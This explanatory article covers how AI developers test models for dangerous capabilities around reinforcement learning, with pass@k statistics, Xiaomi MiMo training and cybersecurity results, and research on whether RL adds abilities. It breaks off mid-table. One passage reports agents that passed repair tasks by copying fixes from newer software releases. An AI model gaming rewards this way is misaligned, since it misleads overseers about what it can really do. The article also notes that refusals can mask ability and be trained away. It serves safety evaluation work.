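# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before, during and after reinforcement learning

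## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and where does reinforcement learning come in training?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, whether or not it tends to do them. Most of the models tested are large language models, which produce text, code or commands one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers mainly test whether these models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attack computer systems, and do AI research without human direction. The results influence how closely developers guard a model and whether they release it.

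Training takes weeks or months and has several stages. One of the last is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earn a reward. Current models get much of their skill at reasoning and at long tasks with tools from this stage, so testing the same model before and after RL can produce quite different results.

### What the tests measure

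Three approaches are common, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe; it takes days, because software does most of the scoring. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe novices lack and would need to cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of a harmful project in a safe form, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how well the two groups do. Simulations come closest to the real danger, but they are too expensive to repeat for every model.

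In practice developers mix these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports a score of 0.58 on a virology exam with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and the company regards anything above 0.80 as notable. The biology experts who worked with the model were less impressed, giving it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). An exam with an answer key can overstate the ability of a model that is weak at open-ended judgement, which is one reason to have people try it as well.

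A low score can also mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and refuses to share it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should measure ability and refusal separately and publish both results. Users find wordings that get round refusals, and customers, or a thief who steals the model, can sometimes train them away. A test of the model with its refusals in place therefore gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do. Having both results helps a developer decide how to release a model. A model with dangerous skills and reliable refusals may be fit to offer through a monitored service but not to publish as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

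Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so developers measure ability with a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well short of being able to run an influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained version refused to try. Both tests were needed to show whether the model could run such a campaign and whether the fully trained version would attempt one.

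Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model for skill and refusal at the same time, and then have to build a helpful-only version specially rather than take it from an earlier stage of training. The helpful-only version can also differ from the released model in other respects. Several of the biology results for Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. The company added that certain faults, such as presenting guesses as firm figures, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

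The results matter most near a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for extra safeguards. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as past this threshold, and it checks conversations with real-time filters, limits who can be exempt from those filters, and secures the model against theft. A higher threshold is the ability to substitute for the few specialists who can develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it.

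OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model met this level. The company responded with stronger protections against harmful use, stricter isolation of the model during development, and encryption of its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some of these measures make sense only if the developer knows or suspects during training what the model can do.

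### The stages of training

Few developers publish the whole course of a model's training. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as the first stage, in which each model learned to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Pretraining supplies most of a model's general knowledge. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but is an unreliable assistant.

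Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code, questions with answers, and written-out reasoning. A shorter stage then taught the model to handle long documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as preparation for RL. It instils habits such as checking a result, going back after a mistake and splitting a problem into parts, which RL later strengthens. The guide cites an experiment in which one RL recipe greatly improved the reasoning of a Qwen model, whose mid-training was rich in reasoning, but failed entirely on a Llama model without such preparation. Developers of agents, which are models that work in steps with tools and react to what the tools return, now also include records of agents at work in mid-training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a mid-training mixture built around these records. Base models from before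 and after mid-training may therefore respond quite differently to the same RL.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. It learns the form of a good response, which means answering the question, following instructions, and laying out its reasoning before the conclusion. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, in which it trained on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and finally RL.

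The early stages take up most of the training time. Training the base model of the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about 9, including roughly 5 for the final RL runs. But RL is easy to extend. After the first release, the institute continued its best RL run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

Not every developer follows this order. Among the models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 went through RL before preference tuning, and one variant of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT. "Before RL" can therefore mean a base model at one company and an extensively trained assistant at another.

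### How reinforcement learning works

Unlike SFT, which needs someone to supply a good answer, RL needs only a way to score the answers the model produces. A widely used RL method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *CriticSearch* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). Each round of GRPO has four steps.

1. The model receives a task and makes a group of separate attempts at it. Because it picks its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ.
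2. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. An update to the parameters makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose 2 attempts out of 16 succeed. The average reward is 0.125, so each success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure one of −0.125. Some versions, such as the one in *SVoT* (2026), also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here gives about 2.65 and −0.38. The formula also limits how far one round can move the probabilities. After the update, the cycle repeats with the slightly changed model.

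If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Xiaomi filters out these groups. Each update in its training used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts. The RL for its larger model cost $2.6 million.

What RL teaches depends on where the reward comes from. In RL from human feedback, the reward is based on people's judgements of the model's outputs, usually through a second model, called a reward model, that is trained to predict what people prefer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook for practitioners, describes this as teaching taste. RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program, which runs the code that the model wrote or compares a number with the known answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* associates this method with mathematics and programming, where answers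 are right or wrong. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the method appeals to developers because the noise from a reward model's errors could swamp the training signal.

RL on agent tasks usually has checked rewards too, but each attempt is a long series of actions rather than a single answer. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In Xiaomi's training, attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, general tool use 12%, and cybersecurity 4%. In the cybersecurity tasks, the agent had to reproduce a known flaw in real software, and a program compared the resulting crash with the recorded one. RL can therefore directly reward a skill that a dangerous-capability evaluation would look for.

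A program can check only what its designers thought of. Some of Xiaomi's agents, told to repair a piece of software, downloaded a newer release and copied the repair from it. Their work passed the tests and would have earned the reward without further checks. Xiaomi removed such leaks from its training tasks and set the reward to zero where it confirmed cheating, which was in less than 2% of attempts. A rising training score is therefore weak evidence that a model is becoming more capable until someone has looked at how the model earned it.

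### Counting rare successes

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For dangerous tasks it is often the wrong number, since someone bent on misuse can try many times. This matters most where success is easy to recognise, as it is when a program either breaks or keeps running. The more general measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

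pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 0.27, so the chance of at least one success (pass@64) is about 73%. An evaluator who allows only ten attempts will see no success in 82% of such tests, and might well report that the model cannot do the task.

In a real test p is unknown. The obvious remedy is to estimate it as c/n, from c successes in n attempts, and put that into the formula, but the answer is then too low on average. The unbiased estimator is

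1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and n must be at least k. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the simple method gives a pass@64 of 73% and the unbiased one 79%.

The calculation applies to one task at a time. If a model always solves one task in fifty and never solves the others, its average accuracy is also 2%, but its pass@64 is still only 2%. Evaluators therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

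The success rate also determines how often RL has a successful attempt to reinforce. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 28% of the time, which is often enough for the model to start improving. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, a group contains a success only 0.16% of the time.

### When a test can take place

A developer, or someone outside the company, can run a dangerous-capability evaluation at six moments.

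| Moment | What the evaluator has | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | A base model, or a checkpoint after mid-training or SFT | Everything that RL will do |
| During RL | A checkpoint from partway through | The remaining RL and any later stage |
| On the final model | The finished parameters | Safeguards, tools and harness |
| Before internal use | The version that the company's own staff will work with, which may not be the final one | Further training; the range of users |
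| Before release | The release candidate, with its safeguards | What users build around it |
| After release | The public model, and whatever outsiders have made of it | New tools, new prompting methods, further training by others |

Tests at different moments measure different models. In the first two rows, the parameters are still changing. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, Xiaomi's larger model went from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL. Training can also branch. Mellum 2 had two SFT checkpoints, one for direct answers and one for extended reasoning, and each went through its own RL run, so testing one reveals little about the other. Once the parameters are fixed, a better harness or prompt can still bring out abilities that the first evaluators missed.

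Anthropic addresses this by testing several snapshots during training and basing its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It is less certain whether a test of one checkpoint applies to a later one. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum warned that benchmarks may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning, and that methods for carrying a result over from a nearby snapshot were "not yet reliable". Waiting for the finished model avoids that problem but is too late for some risks. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires a released model, but a thief can take a checkpoint in the middle of training, and an agent can take unforeseen actions inside the developer's own systems before release.

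## How much does reinforcement learning raise a model's scores, and at what cost?

Published gaps between a model's scores before and after RL range from a few percentage points to more than fifty. The gap depends on how long the RL lasted, what the model had learned beforehand, and how the evaluator tested the earlier version. Developers often publish only the final scores, but in September 2026 Xiaomi reported how its MiMo-V2.6 models' scores changed during a single RL run and what the run cost.

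### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 run

The larger model, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for any one token. The smaller, Flash, has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. After mid-training and a short SFT stage, each went through 30 large steps of RL. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, each run included about 750,000 attempts and took under six days. Xiaomi tracked progress on DeepSWE, the test of long programming jobs, using the average of three attempts at each task.

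| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE score before RL | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSWE score after RL | 72.6 | 65.7 |
| Gain | 14.2 | 17.0 |
| Cost of RL | $2.62 million | $850,000 |

Both models' failure rates fell by about a third. After RL, Flash scored well above Pro's starting score, and its RL cost a third as much as Pro's. A developer who tested only the larger model, and only before RL, would not have known that the smaller one could do so well.

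Scores on DeepSWE and on Xiaomi's tests of office automation and visual design rose over the run as a whole, but Xiaomi notes that they fluctuated between checkpoints. A single test partway through could therefore measure a model during a temporary dip.

A model might also improve only in the software it trained with. To check this, Xiaomi trained a model with four simple harnesses and tested it in three others (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent). Its average DeepSWE score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between its scores in familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. Most of what the model learned evidently carried over, which matters for safety because people misusing a model would choose their own tools.

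### How large was the run?

The RL was tiny compared with pretraining, according to a rough estimate from Xiaomi's token counts. Thirty steps of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each make 81 to 111 billion tokens. That is about 0.3% of the 30 trillion tokens used to pretrain Pro and about 0.2% of the 48 trillion used to pretrain Flash.

Token counts understate the work in RL, because the developer must also generate the attempts and grade them. Xiaomi reports that in Pro's run, updating the model accounted for 43.5% of the cost, generating attempts for 43.8% and grading for 12.7%. If computation is proportional to cost, the whole run used about 2.3 times (1/0.435) as much computation as the updates alone. If updating the model on a token also takes as much computation in RL as in pretraining, RL used between 0.6% and 0.9% as much compute as pretraining.

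This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Long attempts need more computation per token than short texts do, which would raise the true share, perhaps above 1%. But generating text tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, so a dollar spent on attempts buys less computation, which would lower the share.

The price also excludes the research that preceded the run. Luo Fuli, who heads the MiMo team, says in TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) that the team had spent nearly six months studying how far RL could scale. A developer repeating the run with a known method would avoid much of that expense.

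Xiaomi's figure of under 1% can't be generalized, because other companies do far more RL. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL runs of thousands of steps, with up to 12,000 attempts in each. It reports "log-linear" improvement, meaning that each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the training the last one took. Where that pattern holds, a test early in a long run can already show a good part of the eventual gain.

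### What the model had learned before RL

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in January 2025, is an early public example of a very large gap between scores before and after RL. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its V3 base model, without SFT first. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek prompted the model to reason in a set format and rewarded it for answering correctly and following the format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

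Much of that 55-point rise may not come from better mathematical ability. A base model treats a test question as text to continue, so it may write a second question, or solve the problem without putting the answer where the scoring program reads it. Evaluators usually address this by placing a few worked examples before the question for the model to copy. DeepSeek's prompt, which Microsoft AI later reused, describes the format but contains no worked example.

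Suppose that a base model finds the right answer 30% of the time but writes it in the expected format in only half of those cases, so it scores 15%. If RL then raises its score to 60% with perfect formatting, it gains 45 points, 15 of which come from formatting alone. With worked examples in the test, the base model would have scored much closer to 30%.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a score of 39.2% for the chat version of V3, which had been through ordinary post-training. Measured from that score, R1-Zero gained 32 points instead of 55. The 24-point difference between the baselines is not all formatting, because post-training can also improve a model's mathematics, but it is large enough that the 55-point figure should be quoted with care.

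Researchers have continued to run RL from a bare starting point. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied it to a base model with a trillion parameters. The Microsoft AI model had mid-training with extra mathematics and code but had not been trained on written-out reasoning, and the finished version scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. These models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and RL could build on it to develop their reasoning.

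RL raises a model's score less when the model has already trained on examples of agents at work, because much of the improvement comes before the first measurement. Xiaomi's previous flagship, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, even though its model card, *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, lists SFT, large-scale RL on agent tasks and distillation (training on the outputs of other models). V2.6-Pro, which is the same size, scored 58.4 before its own RL. It was 39 points ahead of its predecessor at that stage, and RL added another 14.

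Mid-training on agent transcripts probably accounts for much of the 39 points, although Xiaomi did not isolate its effect. If the transcripts come from a model that has been through RL, the new model learns some of the results of that RL by imitation, so a checkpoint labeled "before RL" can already have many of the behaviors that RL produces.

This certainly happened with a small model that Xiaomi released for outside researchers to train further. Xiaomi started from Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and trained it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 77.4 billion tokens of data generated by MiMo. It then ran separate RL for coding, cybersecurity, general work and visual design.

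| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| JobBench (workplace tasks) | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench, small version | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |

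RL raised every score, but it accounted for 82% of the total gain on SWE-bench Verified and only 10% on AutomationBench, where imitation had already produced most of the improvement. An evaluator could not have predicted the RL gain on one test from the gain on the other.

### Cybersecurity scores

The last row of the table is closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. RL raised the small model's score for reproducing known software flaws from 31.3 to 47.0, using about 1,000 training tasks. Xiaomi drew the training and test tasks from the same distribution, so they closely resemble each other. The result therefore shows how quickly RL can strengthen a skill it rewards directly, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

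Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the large models' RL tasks, or roughly 30,000 attempts if the mix stayed constant. Xiaomi reports that both models improved steadily on its in-house cyber test during the run. Xiaomi's table of final scores doesn't include the models' scores before RL, so the nearest comparison is with the previous generation.

| Test | What the agent must do | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro |
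|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | In-house cybersecurity test | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproduce complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | Get through successive stages of an attack | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Develop a working attack | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

These differences are large, but they reflect everything that changed between the generations: mid-training, SFT, RL, and a last stage in which the models learned from several specialised teachers. That last stage alone could change a score. On DeepSWE, Flash rose from 65.7 at the end of RL to 67.9 in its final form, while Pro fell from 72.6 to 71.9.

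The 0.0 for V2.5-Pro is also odd, because the same model reproduced 40% of the flaws in CyberGym, a similar task. Both the test set-up and the model's lack of skill may have contributed to the zero.

During RL the models practised making a program crash in a specified way, and both now do it nearly every time on CyberGym. They did much worse on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and there the larger model, Pro, scored three times as high as the smaller one. Someone who saw only the CyberGym results would think the two about equally dangerous. Pro's ExploitGym score of 17.8 was still below the 22.1 to 30.3 of the American models that Xiaomi used for comparison.

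### What a gap contains

Like formatting, answer length can raise a score without making the model much more knowledgeable. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose, and on Xiaomi's tests total token use generally rose with the scores. A longer answer gives the model room to check a result and try a second approach. Microsoft AI deliberately allowed for this in its runs by limiting attempts to 8,000 tokens at first and doubling the limit in stages to 128,000. If an evaluator limits the early checkpoint to short answers but not the final model, the difference between their scores will reflect the limit as well as the training.

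Extra computation can also raise a model's score without changing its parameters. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when its developers had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. An evaluator could use the same method on the earlier checkpoint, and the gap between the two checkpoints' scores might then be quite different.

Longer attempts are not always better, though. In a smaller coding run with Flash, Xiaomi found that without a grader to compare the quality of successful attempts, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the limit, and progress became hard to sustain. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, from the coding company Cognition, describes a model that learned to think harder and take more turns on difficult problems, but also overthought and checked itself too much in everyday use.

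An agent can also fail a task it could otherwise complete because it calls a tool that does not exist or formats a call incorrectly. Xiaomi penalised these mistakes during RL, so part of its models' gains probably came from making fewer of them.

The choice of harness can make this part of the gap look large or small. On SWE-bench Verified, the original Qwen model scored 36.4 in one of Xiaomi's simple harnesses and 60.6 in mini-swe-agent. After SFT, it scored 63.9 in the simple harness and 65.3 in mini-swe-agent, gains of 27.5 and 4.7 points. The larger gain must have come largely from learning to work in an awkward harness, since the model could already solve many of those tasks in mini-swe-agent.

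RL had the same effect, but milder. When Xiaomi trained the small model with four harnesses at once, its score on the in-house coding test rose by an average of 7.4 points in those four and 3.9 points in three harnesses not used in training, so about half the gain did not transfer. The result for DeepSWE was more reassuring, with scores in unfamiliar harnesses rising by about 16 points. Xiaomi's result suggests testing in more than one harness before drawing conclusions.

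Refusals can raise or lower the measured gain from RL. The score rises if only the early checkpoint declines hazardous questions, and it can fall if RL includes safety training. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for coding, one for science, and one for helpfulness and safety, and merged them only near the end. The science specialist and the merged model could therefore score differently on a hazardous-knowledge test for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Refusals hardly affect Xiaomi's headline figures, because ordinary programming tests such as DeepSWE give a model little to refuse. On tests about weapons, they could account for most of the gap unless evaluators use a helpful-only version of the model both before and after RL.

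To find out how much is left, an evaluator would have to give both checkpoints the same harness and token limit, show the earlier one worked examples, and remove refusals from both. Any remaining gain is the part most likely to be real skill, whether that means a new ability or an old one made reliable. None of the developers here published a comparison that controls for all of this. Some gain would probably remain in Xiaomi's case, because the DeepSWE gains came after SFT had already taught the models how agents answer and use tools, and the gains held up in harnesses the models had not trained with.

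A model can also improve at a skill it did not practise during RL. Microsoft AI found that adding mathematics, science and competitive-programming problems to its agent training improved the model's software engineering and tool use. The agent tasks did not affect its performance on the science problems. A developer that leaves hacking tasks out of RL may therefore still produce a model that is better at hacking, and would have to test the finished model to find out.

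## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make rare successes reliable?

RL can raise a model's score by making rare successes common, which researchers call sharpening. Sharpening raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k. RL may also cause expansion, which raises pass@k even at large k because the model can now solve tasks that it failed in hundreds or thousands of attempts before RL. Sampling more answers before RL can help an evaluator find rare successes, but not abilities that the model doesn't have yet.

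Reinforcement learning can do both. On standard mathematics and programming benchmarks, researchers have mostly found that it makes rare successes reliable. The clearest cases of new abilities come from artificial tasks in which a model has to combine skills it already has. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a single answer and models much smaller than the most capable ones. The results may be different for agents, which can gather new information as they work.

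### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

Much of the debate responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and versions of these trained with RL but no SFT. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images. They raised k, the number of answers sampled per problem, into the hundreds and in some cases to 1,024.

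At k = 1, the RL-trained models scored higher than their base models. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Some RL-trained models led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but still fell behind at higher k.

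RL can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the trained model never solves B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their data. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100%, and more had a rate of zero. In one run they tracked step by step, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

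A base model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may hit the right number by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test, the results followed the same pattern.

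*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a sampling method that favours answers that are already likely under the base model. The method requires no further training, and its single-attempt scores came close to RL's and sometimes beat them.

Yue and colleagues' own training runs were relatively small, though. Each update used 1,024 attempts (8 at each of 128 problems), compared with about 25,000 in Xiaomi's MiMo run. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would change the result, and suggested that better exploration or interaction with an environment might extend what RL can do.

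### Why it is hard to learn answers that the base model never gives

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so it gets no training signal from the problems for which it most needs new ways of reasoning.

Many RL methods also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe the best result that such training can reach. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

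(old probability) × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A success rate of one in a thousand can then rise to about 96%. A rate of one in a billion rises only to about 0.002%, which is still too low to matter in most tests. The same training can therefore make one rare skill reliable and leave a rarer one practically invisible.

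The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues left it out of their runs and pass@256 still fell. Finding a correct answer at all is a separate difficulty. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, quantified that difficulty in a simplified model. Their learner writes an answer N tokens long, choosing each token from m options. Only one answer is correct, and the learner earns a reward only if it gets the whole answer right.

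Let α be the base model's chance of producing the correct answer. The learner then needs an average of 1/α attempts to see its first reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that a form of RL can reduce the chance of error on such problems to ε with roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A reward query is one check of one answer, and γ measures how clearly the correct tokens stand out from the wrong ones. If α is one in a thousand, the 1/α term is only 1,000. But if the base model does no better than guessing, α is 1/m^N, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

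A combination lock works in much the same way. If a 12-digit lock opens only when every digit is right, there are a trillion codes to try. If it clicks after each correct digit, 120 tries are enough. In the proof, process rewards act like the clicks because they score the answer token by token. With them, the number of tries needed grows with N × m instead of m^N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and m is the number of options for each token.

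Average performance over many problems depends on the ones the base model is least likely to solve. Suppose it has practically no chance on 10% of them. Cutting the average error to 20% may take relatively few queries, because the learner can leave those problems unsolved. Cutting it to 5% means solving at least half of them, which can take exponentially many queries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier. They also proved that no learning method that uses only rewards for complete answers can avoid it in the worst case.

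They saw a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen3-8B. On most problems in MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the post-trained model had a higher estimated success rate than its base model, but both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest ones.

The proof covers the worst case in a system much simpler than a modern language model. It assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed during RL and that each problem has exactly one acceptable answer. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, and practice on easier problems may help with harder ones. RL could therefore still expand a particular model's abilities despite the barrier, though it would probably need some help, such as easier practice problems or rewards for partial progress.

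### RL on very early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues argue that the order of training matters. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of which were mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained one copy of each checkpoint directly with RL, one with SFT on a worked solution to each problem, and one with SFT followed by RL on the same problems.

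After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL. Better formatting probably accounts for less of RL's gain here than it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the researchers showed the base checkpoints eight worked examples before each question.

RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it came directly after pretraining. After SFT, it still raised pass@1, but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suspect that SFT had already shown the model how to solve these problems, so RL could only refine what the model had learned. They conclude that the SFT stage, not RL itself, causes sharpening.

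That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models also went straight from the base model to RL and still showed sharpening. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while the base models in the earlier study often overtook the RL-trained models only at larger k. They may also differ because a small model early in pretraining has far more left to learn than a finished Qwen2.5 model, which could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts.

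The published 18% result comes from RL runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed, so a single failed run on an early checkpoint is weak evidence that RL can't teach a skill.

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the pre-RL score to predict, with little compute, whether RL will work. The score helps rank checkpoints, but it isn't an upper limit on pass@k after RL, since direct RL raised pass@32 above its starting value.

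Pretraining data also affected how much the model gained from RL. On MATH, a model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the smaller one before RL but did not gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. If the same is true of hazardous subjects, extra cybersecurity text in pretraining could increase both a model's initial hacking skill and how much RL later adds to it.

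### Longer training

Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in ProRL, a study of prolonged RL, that RL can add abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), their argument is that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of RL with verifiable rewards in *The Invisible Leash*. They counted the questions a model answered correctly only after RL and those it answered correctly only before. Across whole benchmarks, the losses outnumbered the gains. This is compatible with ProRL's more limited claim that some problems become solvable. For safety testing, the gains matter more than the net change, because a new harmful ability is no less dangerous if the model has lost a different one.

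Abdulsalam and colleagues tested whether RL adds abilities, using a system where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter. They made some problems harder by making the ordinary solution, which applies one rule at a time, too long for the 256-token limit. On the two hardest of five levels, the model solved none of 32 problems before RL, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems this hard within 16 attempts.

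The model had learned shortcuts. For example, where the rules turn "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a", it could replace "bae" with "a" in a single step. These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and didn't become more common than the ordinary steps until about 12,500. An evaluator who tested a checkpoint at iteration 4,000 would have missed most of the change.

This result is less striking than it first appears, because the original model might have solved more of the problems the slow way if the token limit had allowed longer answers. But Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits. After RL, it could find compact solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before RL.

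### Combining skills the model already has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that knows two skills can learn to combine them through RL. They wrote 25 functions that change strings of text and gave them meaningless names, so that no model's pretraining could have included them. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts the quotation marks « and » around each letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»".

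The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model what each function does. They then hid the definitions and ran RL on problems with either one function or two. The test problems combined functions that the model had not seen during RL.

| Functions in the test problem | Accuracy after RL on single functions | Accuracy after RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 25% | 64% |
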